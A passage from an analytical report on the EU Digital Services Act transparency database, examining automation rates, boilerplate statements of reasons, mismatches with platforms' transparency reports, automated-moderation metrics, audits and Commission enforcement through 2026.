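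Google Shopping's share of the database also rose quickly, from 48.3% in the first 60 days to 67.8% in the first 100, which implies that its submissions rose from about 4 million a day to more than 18 million. Some of this increase may have been a backlog, because Kaushal and colleagues noticed that Google Shopping reported its decisions more slowly than it made them. The eight social networks' share fell from 35.5% to 23.8% over the same period, even though they were submitting slightly more statements per day than before.

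The automation rate for the whole database depends on how many decisions each platform submits. Suppose a shopping site submits 60 million fully automated decisions in a week, and social networks submit 40 million, half of them fully automated. The overall rate is 80%. If the shopping site submits 30 million the following week and the social networks' figures stay the same, the rate drops to 71%, even though no platform has changed how it moderates.

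The same applies to the European Commission's figure on the database's front page, which at one point in 2026 showed that 43% of decisions were fully automated, out of 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days. In that average, a rejected product photo counts as much as a suspended account. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an independent monthly tally of the database, reports that Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, and advises readers to choose a platform before calculating totals.

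### What an automation rate leaves out

Even for a single platform with honest entries, readers cannot tell from the automation rate how often the software is wrong. Two networks could each remove a million posts and fully automate 90% of the removals. If the software is wrong in 1% of the automated cases on the first network and 10% on the second, the first makes 9,000 automated mistakes and the second makes 90,000, despite their identical automation rates. Platforms must publish error rates for their automated systems in their transparency reports, but readers cannot connect those overall rates to particular statements.

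A low automation rate is no more reassuring, because the form does not record what the human reviewer did. The same database label could apply to a moderator who reads a whole conversation before removing a comment and to one who spends two seconds agreeing with the software's suggestion.

YouTube's entries for 5 October 2023 suggest that "not automated" may not mean a person decided each restriction. YouTube applied about 732,000 restrictions that day, more than six times its daily median. Nearly all of them disabled ads and were reported as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues found implausible. One possible explanation is that a few people made decisions about advertisers or types of ad, and software then disabled everything that matched. The form can't record that a single human judgement led to thousands of restrictions.

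Full automation can also refer to two different processes. In hash-matching, software computes a digital fingerprint of an upload and compares it with the fingerprints of files that somebody has already identified, such as terrorist videos or copyrighted films. In prediction, a model estimates whether something new breaks a rule. Papaevangelou and Votta note that platforms rely mainly on matching for terrorist and copyrighted material, while hateful or toxic posts may need both software and human review.

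The difference matters when judging the risk of mistakes. If a copy of a known terrorist video matches the list, the main risks are that the original judgement was wrong or that it doesn't apply in the new setting, for example because a journalist is quoting the video. If a classifier flags the beekeeper's post, nobody has judged that text before, and the software may have misclassified it. A platform would record both cases as automated detection and a fully automated decision.

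The rate also covers only decisions to restrict something. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts and sends them all to moderators, who clear 900 and remove 100. The database receives 100 statements and no record of the 900 times moderators overruled the software. If another platform's software removes all 1,000 posts by itself, the database receives 1,000 statements. The database would show that the second platform automated more and removed ten times as much, but not that 900 of those removals might have been mistakes.

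## What the stated reasons explained, 2023 to 2026

Platforms give their reasons for removing a post in the ground, category and free-text parts of the European Commission's form, not in the automation fields. Researchers have found little explanation in any of the three parts, but they disagree about how much the platforms are to blame and how much the form is.

### The law or the platform's own terms

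In their sample of 131 million statements from November 2023, Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms cited their own terms as the ground for 99.8% of decisions and illegality for only 0.2%. Platforms report the category of violation in a separate field. A platform that removes a violent video under its own rules gives its terms as the ground and can still choose "violence" as the category. The 99.8% therefore doesn't measure how often platforms chose a specific category, though later work has sometimes read it that way. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) take it to mean that over 99.8% of statements fall into the catch-all category, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

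Even so, the catch-all was the most reported violation over 180 days in 2026, ahead of unsafe products and breaches of consumer information rules. The European Commission published this ranking on the database's front page without percentages.

The stated ground also does not reliably show whether the content was illegal. Among Amazon's statements citing its terms, 4.7% named a breach of Germany's packaging law and 3.1% a breach of its law on electrical equipment. Amazon submitted about 14 million statements in the sample, so roughly 1.1 million of them treated a breach of German law as a breach of contract. That is about four times the 261,458 statements that all the platforms together marked as illegal content.

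When some platforms marked content as illegal, they filled the field for the legal ground with their own terms or labels instead of a law. Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms. X mostly entered what look like internal labels, such as "NsfwAdultContent", and AliExpress most often entered "Illegal Content".

Platforms have a practical reason to prefer their own terms because they can apply them in every country, while national laws differ. Under the NetzDG, most German networks had likewise checked posts against their own rules first. Kaushal and colleagues point out that a company can change its terms whenever it likes, so users may find it hard to predict what it will remove.

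### Stock sentences

Kaushal and colleagues also examined the free text, starting with the required field for the facts behind a decision. In 99.5% of its statements, Google Shopping submitted the same paragraph, which lists the kinds of information its reviews consider, such as product data and website quality, but not what the review found. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok used one short sentence to say that it had acted on its own initiative, which the form already covers in a separate field.

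Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences between them, one for accounts and one for content. The sentence for content was "This content was determined to violate terms of use". Longer entries were not necessarily more informative. Google Shopping's text averaged 433 characters and Facebook's 55, but neither included any information about the item.

Some platforms gave more information in the field for the contractual ground. A merchant could at least tell what to fix from Google Shopping's most common entry, "Promotional overlay on image", but not from Amazon's, a reference to section S1.1 of its agreement with sellers. Platforms could also link to the rule they had applied, but they left that optional field empty 99.9% of the time.

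AliExpress was the exception, telling sellers, for instance, that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product or that a product looked too much like another company's logo. It wrote most of these explanations in Chinese, which makes them less useful to the European public but not necessarily to the sellers.

Later research suggests that the problem extended beyond the largest companies' first months. According to Ranucci and colleagues, a study by Groesch and colleagues found that nearly half of the platforms it covered gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category label.

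This evidence comes from the public entries, and the notices that users receive may contain more. The hypothetical beekeeper can at least see which post the notice refers to. If platforms send users the same stock sentences, they may be breaking Article 17, which requires clear and specific reasons. Kaushal and colleagues raise that question but don't answer it.

### Matching statements to clauses

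When a platform doesn't say which clause it applied, software might be able to identify it. Aspromonte and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a group of language models that retrieved sections of a platform's terms to explain its statements. *Linking Transparency and Accountability* (Esser and Spanakis, 2025) compared several methods on statements from TikTok.

TikTok's statements include a field that should explain why the content broke the rule. Across about 1.2 billion collected statements, the most common text in this field, about harassment and trolling, made up over 36% of entries. The ten most common texts made up more than 85%.

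Esser and Spanakis then divided five of TikTok's policy documents into 124 passages and drew 100 statements at random. Two of four legal research assistants independently read each statement, chose the passage that matched it best and rated the text from 1 to 4. The ratings averaged 3.40 for clear language and 3.08 for how well TikTok explained the rule, but only 2.20 for how clearly it explained why the content broke that rule.

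One statement about gambling is an example of how a text can score well on the first two ratings and badly on the last. It says that betting can lead to financial loss or addiction, that TikTok bans the promotion of gambling services, and that someone had reported the content. A user who had posted a clip of a poker night would understand the rule but not what in the clip TikTok had seen as promotion.

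The average detail rating of 2.20 is a rough estimate. The two readers gave the same rating just 35% of the time. Esser and Spanakis also put 65% of the statements in the more detailed group, with an average rating above 2.5, which is very hard to reconcile with that overall average.

The readers also struggled to agree in general. They agreed 68% of the time, but they would have agreed on many answers by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, averaged only 0.243.

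The best software combined a keyword search with a comparison of meanings. It ranked a reader's chosen passage first for 71% of statements and in the top five for 89%. The keyword search alone ranked that passage first for 58% of statements, and the language model GPT-4.1, which had to pick a single passage, picked the reader's choice for 25%.

Many of the apparent errors were defensible choices. For the gambling statement, one reader chose a passage about protecting audiences by regulating gambling, while the other chose a long list of things that branded content may not promote. Either could be right, depending on the post, which the database doesn't include. Esser and Spanakis blame TikTok for writing vague statements and for putting many prohibitions into one policy clause.

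Better software could find the clause that most resembles a statement, but that may not be the clause TikTok applied. A user could still use the match to prepare a complaint. But as evidence of how TikTok reached its decision, the match has the same weakness as the after-the-fact explanations of credit models that the CFPB warned lenders about.

### Twenty-five statements from November 2026

Brandes tested more recent statements from a wider range of companies. Brandes went through the 396 platforms listed in the database in random order and took the first statement shown for each on 2 November 2026, skipping platforms that had none, until there were 25 statements. Because of database errors, two of the statements came from later that month. The platforms included Reddit, Pinterest, Airbnb, national marketplaces and a news site.

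Brandes then graded each statement on the same ten questions as the form itself:

| Question | Can the form hold the answer? | Statements answering fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim about the item, and who claimed it? | Partly | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Why was the matter in doubt? | No | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| What material did the decision rely on? | Yes | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
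| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| What was the result, where and for how long? | Yes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| What does the decision not establish? | Partly | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| What must stay true for the restriction to continue? | No | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Could someone else repeat the decision? | No | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| How can someone challenge it? | No | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The platforms always answered questions that needed only a name, a date or a choice from a list. They did much worse at explaining how the rule applied, even though the form has a required field for this. In 18 of the 25 statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Fifteen of these repeated the ground or category, described the process or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but didn't identify what in the item had broken it. Brandes had expected most statements to explain fully how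 the rule applied.

Platforms rarely used free text to supply information that the form has no field for. One platform did write that it "suspected" a user of posting prohibited content, which hints at uncertainty. Another told a host that they could offer short stays again by updating their registration information.

The count of 18 depends on how specific a reason has to be. One platform rejected a picture for a "Photo Quality Issue", and another restricted an item because it contained pre-owned products. Such reasons passed under Brandes's original rule because they identify a feature of the item, even though the platform could use the same words for thousands of others. Under a stricter reading that required a fact about the particular item, 24 of the 25 statements failed. Brandes adopted the stricter reading after reviewing the first 13 statements, but treats the original rule as primary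 because it came first.

The original rule seems fairer for simple cases. A seller who is told that a listing contained pre-owned goods knows what to change, even if many other sellers receive the same sentence. "Photo Quality Issue" is less helpful because the seller has to guess whether the picture was too dark, too small or out of focus.

Only one statement passed under both readings. A platform had removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions, which the platform named, and using neither. Although the explanation was short, the developer could use it to check the claim and then either drop the permissions or show where the extension used them.

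At the other extreme, one platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another platform listed five possible reasons. Its keyword matched one of them, that the content was not in German, but the same entry recorded the content's language as German.

A third platform openly entered a false date for when the content appeared. It explained that the team behind the decision did not know the real date, so it had copied the date of the decision in order to upload the statement. In any measurement of moderation speed, that item would be counted as restricted on the day it appeared. X reported same-day action for all its restrictions in 2023. A similar shortcut could have produced that pattern, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

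A language model assigned the grades and Brandes checked them, but no independent person repeated the work. A simple keyword search agreed with the grades in 93 of the 95 cases it covered, but it did not cover how the rule applied, which is where the two readings differ.

The sample is also small. Even if every grade is right, 18 out of 25 is compatible with anything from about half to 86% of platforms omitting the explanation. It is even weaker evidence about the share of all statements, because a news site with a handful of removals counted as much as a marketplace with millions. Kaushal and colleagues had the opposite problem, since a few enormous platforms dominated their sample. Stock text was widespread whether the researchers counted statements or platforms.

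### Whether the platforms or the form produce boilerplate

One explanation is that platforms prefer to say little, because a precise reason takes more work to produce, and users can contest it and regulators can check it. In the beekeeper's case, a precise reason would have exposed the platform's mistake.

The other explanation is that the Commission's form encourages vague answers. In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) argue that the categories in the required fields are too generic and that the form lacks fields platforms need, which leads platforms to file cases under "other".

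Ranucci and colleagues tested this second explanation. They reasoned that if the categories fit platforms' rules badly, then software with no reason to hide anything should also use the catch-all. In July 2026 they collected the terms and policies of 31 very large platforms and search engines and kept 447 documents in English. They split these into passages and had GPT-4.1 decide which of the form's categories, if any, each passage addressed. The model could assign several categories to one passage and had to quote the text that supported each choice.

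Of the model's 6,225 category assignments, 1,330 (21.4%) went to the catch-all. Intellectual property came second with 753. The catch-all was also the only category that the model assigned to all 31 services. It often appeared alongside a specific category, including 352 times with scams, although platforms should need it only when nothing else fits.

The model's assignments were mostly unreliable, so this is not good evidence against the form. One researcher, who had no legal training, classified 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. Across the 14 specific categories, the researcher agreed with fewer than three in ten of the model's assignments (a precision of 0.298). The model also missed more than half of the categories the researcher found.

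Precision was even lower for the catch-all, at 0.12, compared with 0.67 for unsafe products. If those rates held for all the documents, only about 160 of the catch-all assignments would be correct, compared with about 470 of the 708 for unsafe products, and the catch-all would no longer rank first. The sample is too small to rely on these exact numbers, but the model's errors could account for the catch-all's lead.

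Ranucci and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They treat the model's results as suggestive and say the disagreements might come from overlapping categories, the model's mistakes or the single human reader. The first explanation has some merit, because every post that breaks a platform's rule on scams also breaks its terms. A reader who adds the catch-all category to a passage about scams has therefore not said anything false.

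Some of their percentages also differ between the text and the table. Unsafe products account for 17.5% of assignments for shopping platforms and 0.2% for adult platforms in the text, but 20.5% and 0.4% in the table. For Meta's services, the share for effects on civic discourse is 9.9% in the text and 15.6% in the table. In both versions, shopping platforms' rules deal with unsafe products far more often than adult platforms' rules do, so the discrepancy affects only the size of that contrast.

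Their best evidence comes from reading the form, which requires no model. The optional keywords for the catch-all include nudity, age-specific restrictions and goods that a platform does not permit, but the form also has specific categories for protecting minors and for prohibited products. The beekeeper's removal would therefore fit either the products category or the catch-all, and the form has no rule for choosing between them.

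Most of the categories also describe harms, but many platform rules concern other things. A marketplace may suspend a seller who has not completed an identity check, and a video service may stop paying a user who is not eligible for advertising revenue. The form has no specific category for either, so even a platform that tried to report accurately would have to choose the catch-all or a harm that does not fit.

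The form therefore probably explains some of the vague categories, but it is less likely to explain the empty explanations. The European Commission's instructions require platforms that rely on their terms to explain in writing why the content is incompatible with them. Facebook had the same field as AliExpress but wrote far less in it. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong brand name is easier to describe than harassment. Still, AliExpress shows that a platform can use the form to give specific reasons, even though it reported that software made most of its decisions.

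The Commission's instructions do little to encourage good answers. The sample submission fills the field for the facts with the words "facts about the decision". The DSA requires reasons to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, but does not define how precise that is. A platform that submits stock sentences meets the form's technical requirements and can argue that it has met the legal requirement too.

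Boilerplate can also appear when no one is trying to hide anything. Brandes had earlier designed a format for decision records and published five examples, on decisions as different as labelling a piece of data and approving a software component. Brandes generated them from a template, and all five contained identical text on how to challenge the decision. One described a six-month approval but gave no end date. Brandes had every reason to make these records look good, and automatic checks found nothing wrong with them.

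A platform that turns each policy label into a ready-made sentence can produce the same result on a much larger scale. Once its software has reduced a post to "tobacco promotion", the template cannot restore the detail about the bee smoker. But adopting such a template innocently does not excuse keeping it for years, because the company can read its own statements and see that thousands are the same.

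## Whether the log agreed with other records, 2025 and 2026

Early researchers compared a few figures from the database and the transparency reports by hand, and found that X had contradicted itself about automation. Later researchers compared the two sources more systematically, and the European Commission changed the format of the reports to make comparison easier.

### Three checks on Instagram

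In 2025, Sekwenz and colleagues proposed three checks and tried them on Instagram. An internal check looks for contradictions within one document, for example by adding up the rows of a table. An external check compares different documents, such as a transparency report and the database. A historical check compares a platform's figures over time.

The internal check revealed a large gap in Instagram's first report under the DSA. Instagram said it had removed 76.3 million items, but the categories it listed add up to only 4.9 million, which leaves 71.4 million (94%) without a category. In its second report, Instagram added a row for spam, with 29.6 million removals, and the uncategorised remainder fell to 1.4 million, so most of the uncategorised items in the first report were probably spam. Instagram had labelled the first report's total as including "other violations", so the figure may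 well have been correct, but readers could not learn what most of the removals were for.

The historical check is harder to interpret. Instagram's removals fell from 76.3 million in the first report to 37.0 million, 12.1 million and 6.8 million in the next three, and Instagram did not explain why. The last fall may only reflect a shorter reporting period. The third report ends in September 2024, and the report after the fourth, Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), starts on 1 January 2025. If the fourth report covers only the three months in between, monthly removals rose slightly, from about 2.0 million to 2.3 million.

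For the external check, Sekwenz and colleagues compared the account terminations in Instagram's reports with those in the database:

| Instagram's report | Terminations reported | Terminations in the database | Database compared with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, to September 2023 | 9.51 million | 0.11 million | 9.40 million fewer |
| Second, October 2023 to March 2024 | 15.36 million | 9.04 million | 6.32 million fewer |
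| Third, April to September 2024 | 17.99 million | 12.56 million | 5.43 million fewer |
| Fourth, from October 2024 | 18.46 million | 23.72 million | 5.26 million more |

The first row means little, because the database opened only days before that period ended. In the third period, the database lacked 30% of the terminations that Instagram reported. In the fourth, it held 28% more than Instagram reported.

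Sekwenz and colleagues attribute the mismatch to problems with data integration and definitions. Instagram counts "account terminations" in its reports but "account restrictions" in its statements to the database. If the second term is broader, the database should always show more cases than the reports. It showed fewer in two of the three usable periods, so the difference in terms cannot fully explain the mismatch.

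Late submission fits the last two rows better. If Instagram submitted five million statements in the autumn of 2024 about accounts it had closed that summer, they would be missing from the third period and appear as a surplus in the fourth. Across the two periods, Instagram reported 36.45 million terminations and the database received 36.28 million, a difference of less than 0.5%. This close match could still be a coincidence, since later entries never made up the shortfall of 6.3 million from the second period. Sekwenz and colleagues do not state which dates they used for the fourth comparison. If they compared six months of statements with a report covering three months, that alone could have produced the surplus.

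### What auditors said about logging

The DSA requires very large platforms to commission an independent audit every year. Ernst & Young (EY) audited Instagram in 2024. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, EY described Instagram's "asynchronous logging systems", which record events some time after they happen, as a key obstacle to checking whether its statements were complete. They also quote EY as finding that Instagram had no fully standardised process for reconciling its statements with its reports. They add that Instagram acknowledged in its risk assessment that it had generated some of the data for the database afterwards from logs, not directly from its moderation process. Statements reconstructed later could easily end up in the wrong period.

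These remarks were not a formal verdict on the log. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) compared the audits of 19 very large platforms and search engines and found that EY reached no conclusion on whether Instagram and Facebook had met their duty to submit statements, because the Commission was investigating them. Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the audit's conclusions showed full compliance, but that percentage left out 14 provisions under investigation, so it provides no assurance about the database.

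Some other auditors did check statements against company records. The auditor of Zalando, an online fashion shop, could not find some decisions in the database even though the company had recorded transmission numbers for them. For other decisions, Zalando had no transmission details. Checking against company records is a better test than comparing two publications, because the auditor starts from the company's own list of decisions and can identify the missing ones. YouTube's auditor found that the company had submitted 14% of its statements later than its own four-day target.

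An auditor can also pass a log that contradicts other records. X's auditor found that X had met its duty to submit statements, despite the contradiction over automation. Zornetta infers that the auditor checked whether X submitted statements, not whether they were accurate or complete.

Researchers also cannot assume that the transparency report is correct when it disagrees with the database. Zalando's auditor recalculated figures the company had published in its report and got different numbers. LinkedIn had no documented list of the steps it used to produce its report, so its auditor could not verify the result.

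### The 2025 reporting templates

Until mid-2025, platforms largely designed their own transparency reports, with different categories, reporting periods and measures of automation. Sekwenz and colleagues cite Instagram, which reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, and TikTok, which reported an accuracy of 98.6%. Without shared definitions, nobody could tell from these numbers whose software made fewer mistakes.

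The European Commission adopted common templates in November 2024 and publishes them with instructions. They took effect on 1 July 2025. Platforms must now supply machine-readable files with fixed fields, and very large platforms must all cover the same half-year periods. Each total must equal the sum of its categories, with no action counted twice, a rule that would have prevented the gap in Instagram's first report. The categories correspond to the keywords in the database, so researchers can compare the two without guessing. Very large platforms must also report standard measures of how well their automated systems perform in each of the EU's 24 official languages.

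The templates did not settle what the words in their fields mean, so companies could still disagree about, for example, when a decision is "partially" automated.

### 630 million statements against eight reports

The first reports to use the templates for a full half-year cover July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, May 2026) compared them with all 630.27 million statements that the same eight social networks had submitted in those months.

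The law requires networks to submit their statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat submitted theirs every day with almost no delay, and YouTube's median delay was one day. Facebook and Instagram missed two days in July and caught up at once. Pinterest submitted nothing for 16 days in October. TikTok missed 36 days, and its median delay between making a decision and submitting the statement was 17.6 days. X was the slowest, with a median delay of 30.9 days. In the first 56 days it submitted a few statements on four days and none on the other 52, then worked through the backlog over about three months.

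Trujillo and colleagues then compared the number of actions in each source. They measured the disagreement with a logarithm:

discrepancy = ln(actions in the transparency report / actions in the database)

The result is 0 when the counts are equal, positive when the platform reported more actions than it logged, and negative when it logged more than it reported. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the database had only 0.15 million. The ratio is about 27, so the result is its natural logarithm, about 3.3. Swapping the counts would give −3.3, so the measure gives equal weight to surpluses and shortfalls.

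| Own-initiative actions under the platform's terms | In the database | In the transparency report | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | −0.07 |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | −0.02 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | +0.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | +0.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | +0.43 |
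| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | +3.30 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | +3.36 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | +5.19 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | Not defined |

The logarithm shows proportional differences well but not their absolute size. TikTok's value of 0.43 is much smaller than LinkedIn's 3.30, but it represents a gap of 89.5 million actions, about 23 times LinkedIn's.

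X's statements in the database barely overlap with its transparency report. All of the roughly 220,000 statements concerned illegal content. In the report, X said it had taken no action for illegality on its own initiative. It also listed 20.87 million actions under its terms, none of which appear in the database.

The records also differed on actions prompted by outside notices. Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to let anyone report illegal content. Snapchat attributed 1,755,538 decisions in the database to such notices but only 2,961 in its transparency report. YouTube reported 84 actions following notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports get priority, but the database contained one.

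### Conflicting accounts of automation

The log and other records often differed in how they described decisions, even where the counts matched. As in 2023, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of full automation but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X again logged almost no automation, while logging same-day action on nearly every item.

Trujillo and colleagues grouped fully and partially automated decisions in the database to compare the shares. They measured the difference with Cohen's h, which is 0 when two proportions are the same and about 3.14 when one is 0% and the other 100%. For YouTube's ads, h was 1.5, equivalent to the difference between, for example, 90% and 23%. YouTube logged almost exactly as many ad restrictions as it reported, but described far fewer of them as automated in the log.

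Pinterest had the largest gap. It marked 99% of its statements as having manual detection and a partially automated decision, but said in its report that software alone handled a very high share of its actions. These descriptions conflict, but the size of the gap is puzzling. If partially automated decisions count as automated, Pinterest's automated share in the database should also be around 99%, and the gap should be small. Trujillo and colleagues do not explain this, so the conflict between Pinterest's descriptions is better evidence of disagreement than the size of the gap.

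### Accuracy, precision and recall

The new templates require three measures of automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all items, flagged or not, that the software judges correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software flags. Mistakenly removing the hypothetical beekeeper's post would lower precision, while missing a cigarette advertisement would lower recall.

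For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892, a precision of 0.8635 and a recall of 0.0015. Taken together, these show how an accuracy of nearly 99% can conceal an almost complete failure to find violations. Consider a million items, of which V break the rules:

- The software catches 0.0015V of them and misses 0.9985V.
- Since 86.35% of flagged items are real violations, it wrongly flags 0.0015V × (0.1365 / 0.8635), or about 0.0002V.
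- An accuracy of 0.9892 means 10,800 mistakes in total, so 0.9985V + 0.0002V = 10,800, and V is about 10,800.

About 10,800 of the million items therefore break the rules, and the software catches about 16 of them. It also flags about three harmless items. Software that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy to four decimal places, because nearly all items are harmless.

YouTube's software may not be as ineffective as this suggests, because the result depends on which items YouTube tested. The same reasoning gives the share of rule-breaking items in any platform's test, where A is accuracy, P precision and R recall:

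share = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P]

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
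| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Over 100%, which is impossible |

TikTok probably tested its software on items that were already under suspicion, for instance because the software had flagged them, since it is not credible that 96% of what people post there breaks its rules. High recall on such items is little evidence of how many violations the software misses elsewhere. YouTube's figures for user content imply that violations were rare in the pool it tested, as they would be among ordinary uploads, which makes the test much harder. YouTube's recall of 0.0015 and TikTok's of 0.938 therefore do not show that TikTok's software is hundreds of times better.

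Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy cannot all describe the same set of items, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 0.89. Snapchat may have averaged the results of several systems, and other platforms may have done the same, so the shares in the table are rough. Facebook and Instagram both reported an accuracy of 1.00, which is too rounded for this calculation. By their own measurements, recall was 0.52 on Facebook and 0.73 on Instagram, so the software missed 48% of violations on Facebook and 27% on Instagram.

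### Definitions, timing or misreporting

Trujillo and colleagues caution that the data cannot establish why the two records disagree. They can, however, rule out some explanations for particular gaps.

Timing explains only part of TikTok's gap. The database count includes statements submitted between July and December, so it misses December decisions that TikTok logged in January. TikTok reported about 1.4 million actions a day. If it was 18 days behind in logging decisions at the end of the year, and had no backlog from June to offset this, the delay would account for about 25 million of the 89.5 million missing actions.

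Snapchat's notice counts in the log and in its own report probably differ because the two used different definitions. Snapchat may have logged every user complaint as an Article 16 notice but included only formal legal notices in its report. Facebook's count of complaints under the German NetzDG likewise depended on which reporting route it included.

The largest shortfalls cannot be due to labelling, though, because these companies submitted too few statements, however labelled, to cover the actions in their reports. Snapchat submitted 2.45 million statements of all kinds but reported 19.79 million own-initiative actions. LinkedIn submitted 0.18 million statements against 4.01 million actions, and X submitted 0.22 million against 20.87 million. Excluding its ad restrictions, YouTube submitted at most 2.9 million statements against 29.95 million actions on user content.

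Some of the missing actions may have been taken against spam, which is largely exempt from statements of reasons and made up most of the removals in Instagram's second report. The platforms could test this explanation by publishing how many actions they left out under the exemption.

Separate software could also explain the mismatches. YouTube's ad restrictions match almost perfectly, but its actions on user content do not, which might happen if the company had fully connected only its advertising system to the database. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that different teams produced X's transparency report and its statements, because the report was far more detailed and coherent. Meta says limits in its processes or products sometimes prevented it from giving separate figures for Instagram.

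There is less reason to suspect that platforms hid actions deliberately. A company that wanted to conceal 20 million actions would be unlikely to publish the total in its transparency report. But a total does not replace the individual statements, and innocent causes become a weaker excuse the longer the problems continue. By late 2025, X had been submitting implausible entries for two years, and any platform could have found the largest gaps by comparing two of its own numbers.

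### What matching records cannot prove

Facebook's and Instagram's statements and reports had some of the most closely matching counts, but that does not prove the counts are accurate. If a company produces its statements and its report from the same internal table, the two will match even when the table is wrong. They will also match if the company leaves the same decisions out of both. The beekeeper's removal could appear in each record as an action against tobacco promotion, and a researcher comparing them would find no discrepancy.

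A regulator that rewarded only agreement might make this worse. The easiest way for a platform to comply would be to calculate its report directly from its statements. That would end the confusion over definitions and dates, but the comparison would no longer reveal missing decisions.

A better check uses information the platform does not control. Trujillo and colleagues did this with the user numbers that Google, YouTube's parent company, must report for each country. Google reported 47 million monthly signed-in users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. The researchers added 8.5 million businesses and 2 million foreign tourists to the population and still found 1.65 users for every person or business that could have had an account. Google says the number should generally not exceed the population plus the number of businesses.

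No statistics office counts removed posts, so the database can't be checked against official figures. An auditor could instead sample removals from the platform's own systems and look for each one in the database, much as Zalando's auditor did. Outsiders could also post test content and see whether its removal produces a statement, but this is hard without the platform's help because the public entries do not identify individual posts.

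Matching records reveal even less about equal treatment. Suppose the database and the transparency report both showed 300 removals of Slovenian posts for tobacco promotion and 3,000 removals of English ones. If 600 Slovenian and 6,000 English posts had broken the rule, the platform would have removed half in each language. If 300 Slovenian and 30,000 English posts had broken it, the platform would have removed all of the Slovenian ones but only a tenth of the English ones. All 300 Slovenian removals could also be posts about bee smokers that the platform mistook for tobacco promotion. The published figures would be the same in every case, and nobody could tell which was true without seeing the posts.

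Error rates for each language, which platforms are asked to report in the templates, could partly fill this gap. In the first round, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Even a full set would depend on each platform's own judgement of which posts broke its rules, so a company that wrongly treats bee smokers as tobacco products would count the beekeeper's removal as correct.

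## What regulators, auditors and users did with the log

Researchers reported the first contradictions in the log within months of its opening. The European Commission could have pursued the companies concerned. By 5 December 2026 it had fined three companies under the Act, but it has not announced a false, missing or empty statement of reasons as grounds for any fine or finding.

### Fines, findings and commitments

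As Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission in a DSA case asks a company for information, opens proceedings and may then issue preliminary findings, to which the company can reply. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In what Peers likens to a settlement, a company can avoid a fine by offering commitments to change its practices, and the Commission then makes those commitments binding.

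The European Commission's list of enforcement steps gives dates but not grounds. The grounds appear in announcements of individual cases, such as *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns children under 13, and *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, which concerns illegal products.

| Company | Main steps | Subject |
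|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million fine, December 2025; action plan accepted, July 2026 | Blue checkmarks, information about ads, researchers' access to data |
| Temu | €200 million fine, May 2026; further preliminary findings, November 2026 | Illegal products |
| AliExpress | Commitments, June 2025; €550 million fine, July 2026 | Illegal products; the commitments also covered complaints, ads and researchers' access |
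| TikTok | Commitments, August 2024 and December 2025; preliminary findings, October 2025 and February, July and November 2026 | The TikTok Lite app, the public archive of ads, researchers' access, addictive design, minors' accounts, recommendations |
| Meta | Preliminary findings, October 2025 and April, July and December 2026; commitments, November 2026 | Researchers' access, children under 13, addictive design, scam ads; the commitments cover reporting and appeals |
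| Pornhub, XNXX and Stripchat | Preliminary findings, March 2026 | Protection of minors |

X's fine was the first under the DSA. X was fined for deceiving users with its checkmarks, obscuring information about ads and shutting out researchers, according to a statement by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reprinted in SHMA's *EU Digital Services Act*. By then, X had spent two years submitting statements that contradicted its own transparency report. Its action plan won't necessarily fix those contradictions, because it deals with the ad archive and researchers' access (Chapman, 2026, *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*).

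AliExpress received the largest fine, even though it had given some of the most specific reasons in the database's first months. Chapman reports that the company had failed to assess and reduce the risks from illegal products. According to eucrim, a European law journal, the Commission had also preliminarily found that AliExpress penalised repeat offenders too lightly and let traders manipulate its moderation systems. These failures concern products that stayed on sale, which a regulator could not have found in the database because it contains only restrictions.

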